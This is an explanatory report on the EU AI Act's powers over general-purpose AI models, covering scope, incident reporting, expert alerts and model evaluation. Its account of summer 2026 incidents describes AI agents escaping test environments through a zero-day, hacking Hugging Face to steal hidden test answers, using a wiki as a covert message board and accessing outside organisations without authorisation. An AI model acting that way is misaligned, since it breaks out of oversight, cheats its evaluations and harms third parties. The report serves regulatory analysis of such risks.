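# EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models in a crisis

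## The laws involved and what restriction, withdrawal and recall mean

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those that OpenAI, Google and Mistral develop, and another for the applications that people use. If a model or an application proves dangerous, public authorities can in some circumstances limit its supply in the EU, stop the supply, or have it disabled for people who already use it. Which authority has these powers depends largely on whether the product is a model or an application, and on which company developed it.

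Several other laws affect these powers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act was amended because late technical standards and national supervisory structures had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected. Also in July 2026, the European Commission adopted a Procedural Regulation, (EU) 2026/1755, on how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings against their providers. National authorities use the older and more general Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, to check all kinds of products, and its powers also apply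 under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The July 2026 changes moved some powers from national authorities to the EU level, so earlier commentary is often wrong about who may act.

### Models and systems

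An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. People cannot do much with it until someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, to make what the AI Act calls an AI system. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission quotes the Act's recital that models are "essential components of AI systems" but are not systems themselves.

CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, uses ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. The large language model underneath ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI model. That model and the interface OpenAI built for users together form an AI system. If a recruitment firm with no ties to OpenAI buys access to the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, that tool is a second AI system. The recruitment firm is the tool's provider, meaning the company that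 puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of both the model and ChatGPT.

If something goes wrong, a different authority is responsible in each case:

- **The model.** Under activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers to enforce the duties of model providers.
- **ChatGPT.** The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is the only supervisor, because the same company developed the model and the system. This is the rule in the European Commission's *Article 75* as amended in July 2026, with exceptions for, among others, systems in critical infrastructure.
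- **The recruitment tool.** A national market surveillance authority supervises it, because its provider did not develop the model. If the firm had built the tool into one of the very large platforms designated under the DSA, the AI Office would supervise it instead.

How far a measure reaches also depends on its target. An order against the recruitment tool leaves the model available to every other customer, but an order that takes the model off the market would affect ChatGPT, the recruitment tool and all other products that depend on it, including products that have caused no harm. A national authority that traces a fault in the recruitment tool back to the model cannot order OpenAI to change the model. It can ask the Commission to use its powers, where that is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its work.

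### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different applications. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists access through a programming interface (API), downloads, cloud services and integration into an application as ways of placing a model on the market. A developer that offers its model only through a chatbot has therefore still placed the model on the market. The Act's exemptions for research and some transitional rules for older models affect the reach of the Commission's powers.

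A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, this risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The European Commission's examples include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over a model that acts autonomously.

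The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter this group. One is to have high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable tools and benchmarks. Because capability is difficult to measure, the legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. The threshold applies to the total over the whole of training, not to the computers' speed. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue in that notification that the model should not count as one with systemic risk.

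The other way is designation. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from a panel of scientific experts, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first kind. Designation can cover models that the presumption misses, since computation is only a proxy for capabilities and a developer with better training methods could reach the same capabilities below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

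Unlike other model providers, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A breach of these duties is one of the grounds on which the Commission can use its powers.

### The institutions

The Commission is the EU's executive body. The AI Office is part of it and has no separate legal existence. Article 3(47) of the AI Act describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The Act still uses both names, but this makes little difference to a provider. Under Article 93, for instance, "the Commission" may request measures from a provider, while "the AI Office" may first open a structured dialogue.

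Two advisory bodies assist the Commission. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European AI Board has one representative per Member State and that researchers consider its tasks limited to advice and coordination. The Board cannot order a provider to do anything. The scientific panel consists of independent experts selected by the Commission, and its formal warnings can lead the Commission to designate a model.

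Each Member State must name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. Notifying authorities oversee the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale, and have no real part in a crisis. Market surveillance authorities check systems that are already on the market. Member States had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin reports that the Commission's list in March 2026 had contact points for only eight of the 27. The list is an imperfect measure of readiness, but it fits the complaint in the Omnibus about late national structures and suggests that the national route may work much better in some countries than in others.

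### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the strongest measures the Commission may request are that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". How binding such a request is depends on other parts of the AI Act. A more basic difficulty is that the meaning of these measures is unclear for models, because Article 3 defines only withdrawal and recall, and only for AI systems.

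Article 3(17) defines *withdrawal of an AI system* as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Article 3(16) defines *recall of an AI system* as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once deployers have it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for purely private purposes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus changed neither definition.

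The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product law, where they are easy to apply. If a kettle can catch fire, withdrawal means taking it off the shelves and recall means asking buyers to return it.

*Restriction* has no definition, but its meaning is fairly easy to work out. Under Article 3(10), "making available on the market" means supplying a system or a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This definition, unlike the other two, expressly includes models. Restricting the making available of a model therefore means limiting that supply without ending it. For example, a provider might offer the model only to customers it has vetted, switch off a dangerous function, or stop offering downloads while still providing access through its own servers.

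The obvious way to fill the gap for withdrawal and recall is to apply the definitions for systems to models. Withdrawing a model would then mean stopping its further supply, and recalling it would mean getting back or disabling what customers already have. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation, gives this reading some support. Its possible interim measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which is very close to the definition of withdrawal, with a model in place of a system. But an implementing regulation cannot change the meaning of the Act on which it rests, so the wording indicates how the Commission thinks without settling what the terms mean for models.

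Even on this reading, it is unclear whether withdrawing a model would cut off existing customers. The distinction between withdrawal and recall depends on when a product changes hands, but a model that runs on its provider's servers never changes hands. The definition of "making available" could mean that OpenAI supplies the model each time a customer sends a request, or only once, when the customer signs up. In the first case, a withdrawal would already cut off existing customers, and a recall would add almost nothing. In the second, existing customers could keep using a withdrawn model until it was recalled.

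It is also unclear from whom a provider would have to recall a model. The definition of recall refers to deployers, who are defined as users of systems rather than models. A model's direct customers are often companies like the recruitment firm, which build their own systems with it and sell them. A recall could cover only that firm's access to the model, or it could extend to the employers who use its tool. This matters mainly if the firm has downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers, in which case a recall may also be hard to carry out. If the firm uses the model through an API, cutting off its access also stops the tool.

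The Commission can still use these powers, because it can specify in each case what the provider must do. An instruction to close API access to EU customers by a certain date, for example, leaves little room for argument about the word "withdraw". The ambiguity would matter more in court, where a provider facing a fine could argue that there is no explanation in the Act of what recalling a model involves.

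### When the rules apply

Different parts of the AI Act apply from different dates, and a power cannot be used before the part that grants it applies. The table follows ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* in its amended form and adds the dates for older models and for the Procedural Regulation.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and most prohibitions of particular AI practices |
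| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on the EU and national institutions |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over models, including fines; market surveillance of AI systems; transparency duties |
| 10 August 2026 | Procedural Regulation |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
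| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems connected with products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I |

Model providers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" that will continue. The formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Omnibus did not change their start date of 2 August 2026. The Procedural Regulation followed on 10 August, according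 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems connected with Annex I products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, but until December 2027 the recruitment tool's provider has no duty under the Act to meet the high-risk requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight. Until then, a national authority cannot order the tool off the market for breaching those requirements and would need other grounds.

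### The routes available in a crisis

Under the AI Act, no institution can gain wider powers by declaring an emergency. Even during a crisis, authorities must base their action on a provider's breach of its duties or on the risk that a particular model or system presents. The DSA does define a crisis, as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health, but its special powers apply to very large platforms and search engines.

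The Commission ordinarily starts by requesting information about a model and, if necessary, evaluating it. It may then request that the provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Procedural Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures on a first look at the evidence, before it opens formal proceedings. National market surveillance authorities can act against applications such as the recruitment tool. The AI Office can act against ChatGPT and other systems that model developers build themselves, and against AI within the very large platforms and search engines. Under the DSA's crisis mechanism, the Commission can also require those platforms and search engines to take measures of their own. This would affect an AI model only if the model is part of such a service or the service spreads the model's output.

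## Which models the Commission's powers reach

The Commission can act against a model only if the AI Act applies to it. The Act clearly applies to most commercial models, because their providers sell access to them in the EU. The limits of its scope matter for models that a company is still testing or uses only in-house, for military uses, and for models that were on the market before the rules began.

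### Placing on the market

Under Article 3(9) of the Act, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, so a provider does this only once for each model. Article 2(1) applies wherever the provider is located, so it covers a Californian company that sells API access to a customer in Lyon as well as a company in Paris. But a developer that never supplies a model in the EU generally has no duties there as a model provider, however dangerous the model is.

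Companies also use their own models internally, for example to write software, sometimes before releasing them. According to Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them.) The recital makes an exception for models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, its next sentence excludes models that a developer uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

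The AI Act may cover a powerful model while its developer uses it for everyday work, but not while the developer is only testing it. Everyday work and testing overlap in an AI laboratory, where an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser) might write code for the next model while researchers study the agent's behaviour.

### Research and testing before release

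Article 2 has two exclusions for research, and both are still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, such as a model that a university builds to study how language models learn grammar. The words "sole purpose" keep this exclusion narrow, so a company that intends to sell its model can rarely rely on it. Under recital 25, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act. For example, the Act still covers ChatGPT when a chemist uses it in the laboratory.

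Article 2(8) is more useful to such a company because it depends on timing. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to the activity, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release (Springlex, *Article 3 Definitions*). A company can therefore argue that the Act exempts its tests and that a model under test is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model.

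The legislators wanted to let developers experiment without going through compliance for every prototype. That made sense when the main danger of an AI product came from customers using it. It is less suited to models that can cause harm outside the company during a test.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor operates them. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each Member State.

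The Act's military exclusion does not cover systems that are also sold or used for other purposes. Under recital 24, the Act applies to a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, and to a military system if someone starts to use it for ordinary policing.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models. If a defence ministry plans its operations with a system built on a commercially available model, the system is outside the Act, but the model is still covered because its provider has placed it on the ordinary market. The Commission could request that the provider withdraw the model from that market, but it would have much more difficulty justifying a measure that also disabled the ministry's system. The position is less certain for a model that a company develops only for armed forces. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover such a model,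 but the Commission would find it hard to defend an order against it, given what the treaties reserve to the Member States.

### Models from before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must take the necessary steps to comply with their obligations by 2 August 2027. The Act does not expressly state whether the Commission can use its powers on these models in the meantime.

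Whether the Commission can act on an older model before August 2027 probably depends on its reason for acting. Until then, it cannot treat the provider as in breach of duties that the provider still has time to meet, so it has no basis for a compliance order or a fine on that ground. But some of the Commission's powers do not require a breach, and Article 111(3) does not postpone these powers because it applies only to providers' obligations. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. If the evaluation leads to serious and substantiated concern about a risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it under Article 93.

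The better view is that the Commission can already act on the risk from an older model, but no EU court has ruled on the point. A provider could argue that answering the Commission's requests is itself an obligation under the Act and so can also wait until 2027. If so, the Commission could not make the provider answer even a simple question about an older model for the first year of its powers. The extra time for older models makes more sense as a chance to prepare documentation and risk assessments than as immunity for a model that proves dangerous.

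It is also unclear which models count as old. Developers first pre-train a model, a long stage in which it learns from a very large body of data, and then refine it in shorter stages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, address the question of age through the model's "lifecycle". According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the guidelines treat the original provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. A provider that released a model in early 2025 and improved it in 2026 without a new large pre-training run could therefore claim the 2027 deadline for the improved version. If another company significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025, Clifford Chance thinks the rules should apply to that company for the modified model, but expects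 questions about how this would work in practice.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The first real test of these limits began with an incident that, as Tech Policy Press noted, came just days before the Commission's powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The Next Web reported that two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, escaped from a secure test environment. They used a zero-day, a software flaw with no fix yet, to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems that run Hugging Face's service to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking.

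Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August) links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI on this case, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The date matters because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the matter for weeks.

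On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Researchers had that day published details of an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software repository. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

Reports differ on whether the Commission sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands under Article 91, in late August or in October. Its own statements indicate that there were two rounds:

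- **Late August.** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in the 26 August article that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She did not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered security, the access that companies give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models.
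- **After 9 October.** The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, states that since that meeting the panel has contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

The Commission therefore first used the power in August, and the requests with the panel's questions about the incidents followed in October or November. Virkkunen's speech in Dublin on 14 October seems to conflict with this timeline, but she was probably describing the August round, since the requests she mentioned covered the same topics of security, external evaluation and monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, connects the speech with a Euronews report on the two companies. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic also received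 requests in August is not public. The Commission left this open in September, and Virkkunen had said in August that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

In the later round, the Commission asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies replied, and in early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's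 sources nevertheless expected the Commission to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission had not yet found that either company had broken the law.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case because both incidents happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

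This reading is closest to the wording of Article 2(8), which has no exception for tests that go wrong. It does except testing in real-world conditions, but Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An escape from a closed test environment is hard to describe as such a trial.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different argument, that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase but can do so if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The hack of Hugging Face also affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the Commission wants to intervene, but the Act gives little support for the argument. Article 2(8) depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the EU market,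 not on whether the model has had effects there. OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face's customers in the EU, but OpenAI did not supply the models to them through the hack.

Bloomberg's sources described a stronger argument to the effect that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models, and it covers risks that arise from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. A duty to deal with the risks of development would achieve little if it began only when development was over. Other documents support this view:

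- **The Commission's guidance.** The 2025 guidelines start a model's lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run", as PPC Land quotes them, which is well before release. In its general FAQ, the European Commission tells providers to notify it when they are "developing" a model with systemic risk.
- **The Code of Practice.** This is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission (2025) announced during its preparation that it would cover the duties in Article 55 "throughout the lifecycle of the model". The final Code keeps that approach and includes loss of control among the risks that its signatories must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

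Neither the guidelines nor the Code can settle the dispute. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation, which does not bind the courts. The Code describes how to meet the duties in Article 55 but does not change when those duties begin.

Article 55 and Article 2(8) can be read together, however. A provider that releases a model would have to show that it assessed and reduced the risks during development as well as afterwards, and the Commission could examine that work once the model was on the market. If the provider never released the model, the duty would not arise. This reading gives effect to the word "development" in Article 55 and leaves Article 2(8) intact. The Commission could penalise careless containment during development once the model was released, but it could not intervene in a test of an unreleased model.

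The cases may also depend on whether the models were already on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before that point. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the test took place, the exclusion would not apply to it. The exclusion might not cover an unreleased version of Sol either, because under the guidelines a new version from the same large pre-training run belongs to the same model. The lawyers assume that the models were unreleased, but The Next Web described Sol as a flagship, which suggests that OpenAI may have been selling it somewhere. The public cannot yet tell whether the models were on the EU market, because the Commission has declined to say which versions are available there.

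OpenAI could also argue that it should not be fined for conduct that ended before the Commission had the power to fine it. The attack on Hugging Face happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines under the Act began, although the duties in Article 55 had applied for a year by that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the weaknesses in risk assessment or security continued after that date. Its question about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help it to show this.

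### A crisis that begins inside a laboratory

If a dangerous model escapes from a laboratory, the Commission's legal position depends on what the company had been doing with it. The Commission's case is strongest if the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on the EU market. If the company has not released the model but uses agents built on it for everyday work, the Commission can cite recital 97 to argue that the systemic-risk duties apply. The company can answer that a recital cannot create duties for a model that was never on the market. If the model is unreleased and still being tested, the company has the stronger argument from the text, and the Commission would need a court to accept a broad reading of Article 55.

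Even a favourable judgment might not help much during the crisis. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all limit the supply of a model to customers, and an unreleased model has no customers. The Commission would need the company to contain the model, secure its computers or stop the test. It could request these measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if the Act applied to the model. It would have better grounds to keep the model off the EU market afterwards, because the exclusion for testing ends when the company releases the model.

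The Commission also has some indirect influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have other models on the EU market. It can ask how the companies secure those models and assess their risks, and it could act against the models if an escape reveals a weakness that they share. It has no such influence over a developer that sells nothing in the EU. Other laws, such as national laws against hacking, may still apply to the consequences of an escape, but they do not give the Commission power over the model.

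The Commission first has to learn that something has happened. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is one that leads to certain kinds of harm, including death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape that the company stops before it causes such harm may therefore fall outside the reporting duty. According to Euronews, members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission went beyond the reporting duty when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose all breaches of containment, but it did so only after the companies had disclosed the first ones.

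## From first warning to evaluation of a model

The Commission usually learns from others that a model is dangerous. Under the AI Act, the model's provider, the scientific panel and companies that build products on the model have formal channels for warning the Commission. It can then demand documents from the provider and, if it still does not know enough, test the model.

### Incident reports from providers

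Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act does not specify a number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. Its deadlines, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, depend on the kind of harm and run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

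| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

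(Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)

A provider must report once it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, even without proof. If it lacks some of the required information, it records what is missing and files the report anyway. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

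These deadlines have limited legal force. Meta declined to sign the Code (PPC Land, 2026), so it only has to meet the Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay". Missing a deadline in a voluntary code is not in itself an infringement, so even when a signatory reports late, the Commission would have to argue that the delay was undue under the Act.

The Code also covers events that the Act may not. Cybersecurity breaches have their own row in the table, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A provider could therefore have five days under the Code to report a hack that it has no legal duty to report, if the hack does no serious harm to property, infrastructure or people's rights.

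According to Arnold and Llerena (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Under the Code, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline ran from when it learned of its models' involvement, not necessarily from when the attack happened or Hugging Face noticed it.

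OpenAI also reported that its agents had taken over a wiki, although that case fits the definition poorly. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights rules. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack. The AI Office still knew about that attack and was in contact with the company.

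Providers have a reason to read the threshold narrowly, since a report can look like an admission of fault. To reduce this fear, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also covers near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis explains that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to revise their safety plans, but do not have to report each one.

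### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office without waiting for the provider. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

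*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the voting rules. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but issuing one takes a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes if every seat is filled. The panel's rules of procedure must include a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a set time count as agreeing, so the panel could approve an alert without meeting.

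The AI Office then has two weeks from receipt of a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, which delays the deadline. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but the AI Office can close an alert without taking any measure.

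The panel may suspect a danger but lack the evidence to persuade 31 members. In that case, one third of the members can authorise a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, to ask the AI Office to request information from the provider. The AI Office again has two weeks to process the request, and it can refuse if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, the panel still has to wait for the provider's reply before voting on an alert, and the AI Office then gets another two weeks. The full sequence would take well over a month, so in a fast-moving crisis the panel would do better to issue an alert on the evidence it has.

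### Complaints from companies that use a model

A company that builds on a model may notice a fault before anyone else outside the provider. Article 89 of the Act (in the Future of Life Institute's copy) gives such "downstream providers" a right to complain. The recruitment firm that built its tool on OpenAI's model would qualify, but the employers who use the tool would not. The AI Office does have a separate channel for complaints about AI systems it supervises.

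The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened two days before the enforcement powers began, requires a signed form, emailed in any official EU language. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies to complain, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. Having to identify itself may deter a company whose product depends on the provider it is accusing, although the Commission promises confidentiality. Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use an anonymous whistleblower tool instead.

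The complaints channel has two weaknesses as a warning system. A complaint must allege that the provider breached its duties, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough by itself. The Commission also has no deadline for responding. If a complaint led to formal proceedings, however, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the proceedings.

### Requests for documents and information

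The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to request the documents that a provider must keep under the Act and any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a time limit and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider.

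The Act sets no minimum or maximum for the time limit. In an emergency, the Commission could give a provider a few days. Some of the material should already exist, because signatories of the Code undertake to keep descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures ready for the AI Office. Explaining an incident takes longer, since the provider may still be investigating it.

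Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge a provider's compliance without reliable information about its models. Requests also turn voluntary cooperation into a legal duty. According to a Euronews report summarised by Bot Mutiny, the Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

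A request for information relies on the provider's account of its model. If the provider has misunderstood the model or has not run the relevant tests, even an honest reply will not reveal the danger.

### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model by testing it directly, on two grounds. The Commission can assess whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained through an Article 91 request is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert. The second ground is faster in a crisis because it does not require a prior request for information or a suspected infringement.

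It does not cover models that are not classed as having systemic risk, although the panel can issue alerts about them. For instance, if an alert concerned a smaller model with an unexpected ability to design pathogens, the Commission would have to either designate it as a model with systemic risk first or evaluate it for compliance after an unsatisfactory reply to a request.

On either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which can give its opinion but cannot veto an evaluation. Article 92 does not specify the form or length of the consultation. This could matter because the Board meets rarely. Uuk reports that it met on 18 November 2026 and that its next meeting is expected in early March. Since the Act does not require a meeting, the Commission could presumably ask members for written views within a day or two. But if it gave them no real chance to respond, the provider could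 argue for annulling any decision that followed.

After a qualified alert, Article 90 requires the Commission only to have "informed" the Board before using its powers. A provider could object that Article 92, the more specific rule on evaluations, still requires consultation. The Commission would be wise to consult the Board with or without an alert, because a written consultation can be quick.

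### What access the Commission can demand

To evaluate a model, the European Commission adopts a decision requesting access to it. Under Article 92, the decision must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the time limit, and the fines for failing to provide access. Under Article 2 of the Commission's Procedural Regulation, it must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum standards for how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle, so that a provider cannot formally comply while giving access too slow for serious testing.

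The Commission may request access to the API that customers use, the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. Their access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees.

Evaluators can learn more about a model if they have more access than a customer does. With the weights, they can retrain the model to find out what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. Access to the hosting infrastructure helps them judge whether an outsider could steal the model, or whether the model could escape. With the same access as employees, they can test internal versions, which may have fewer restrictions than the one on sale.

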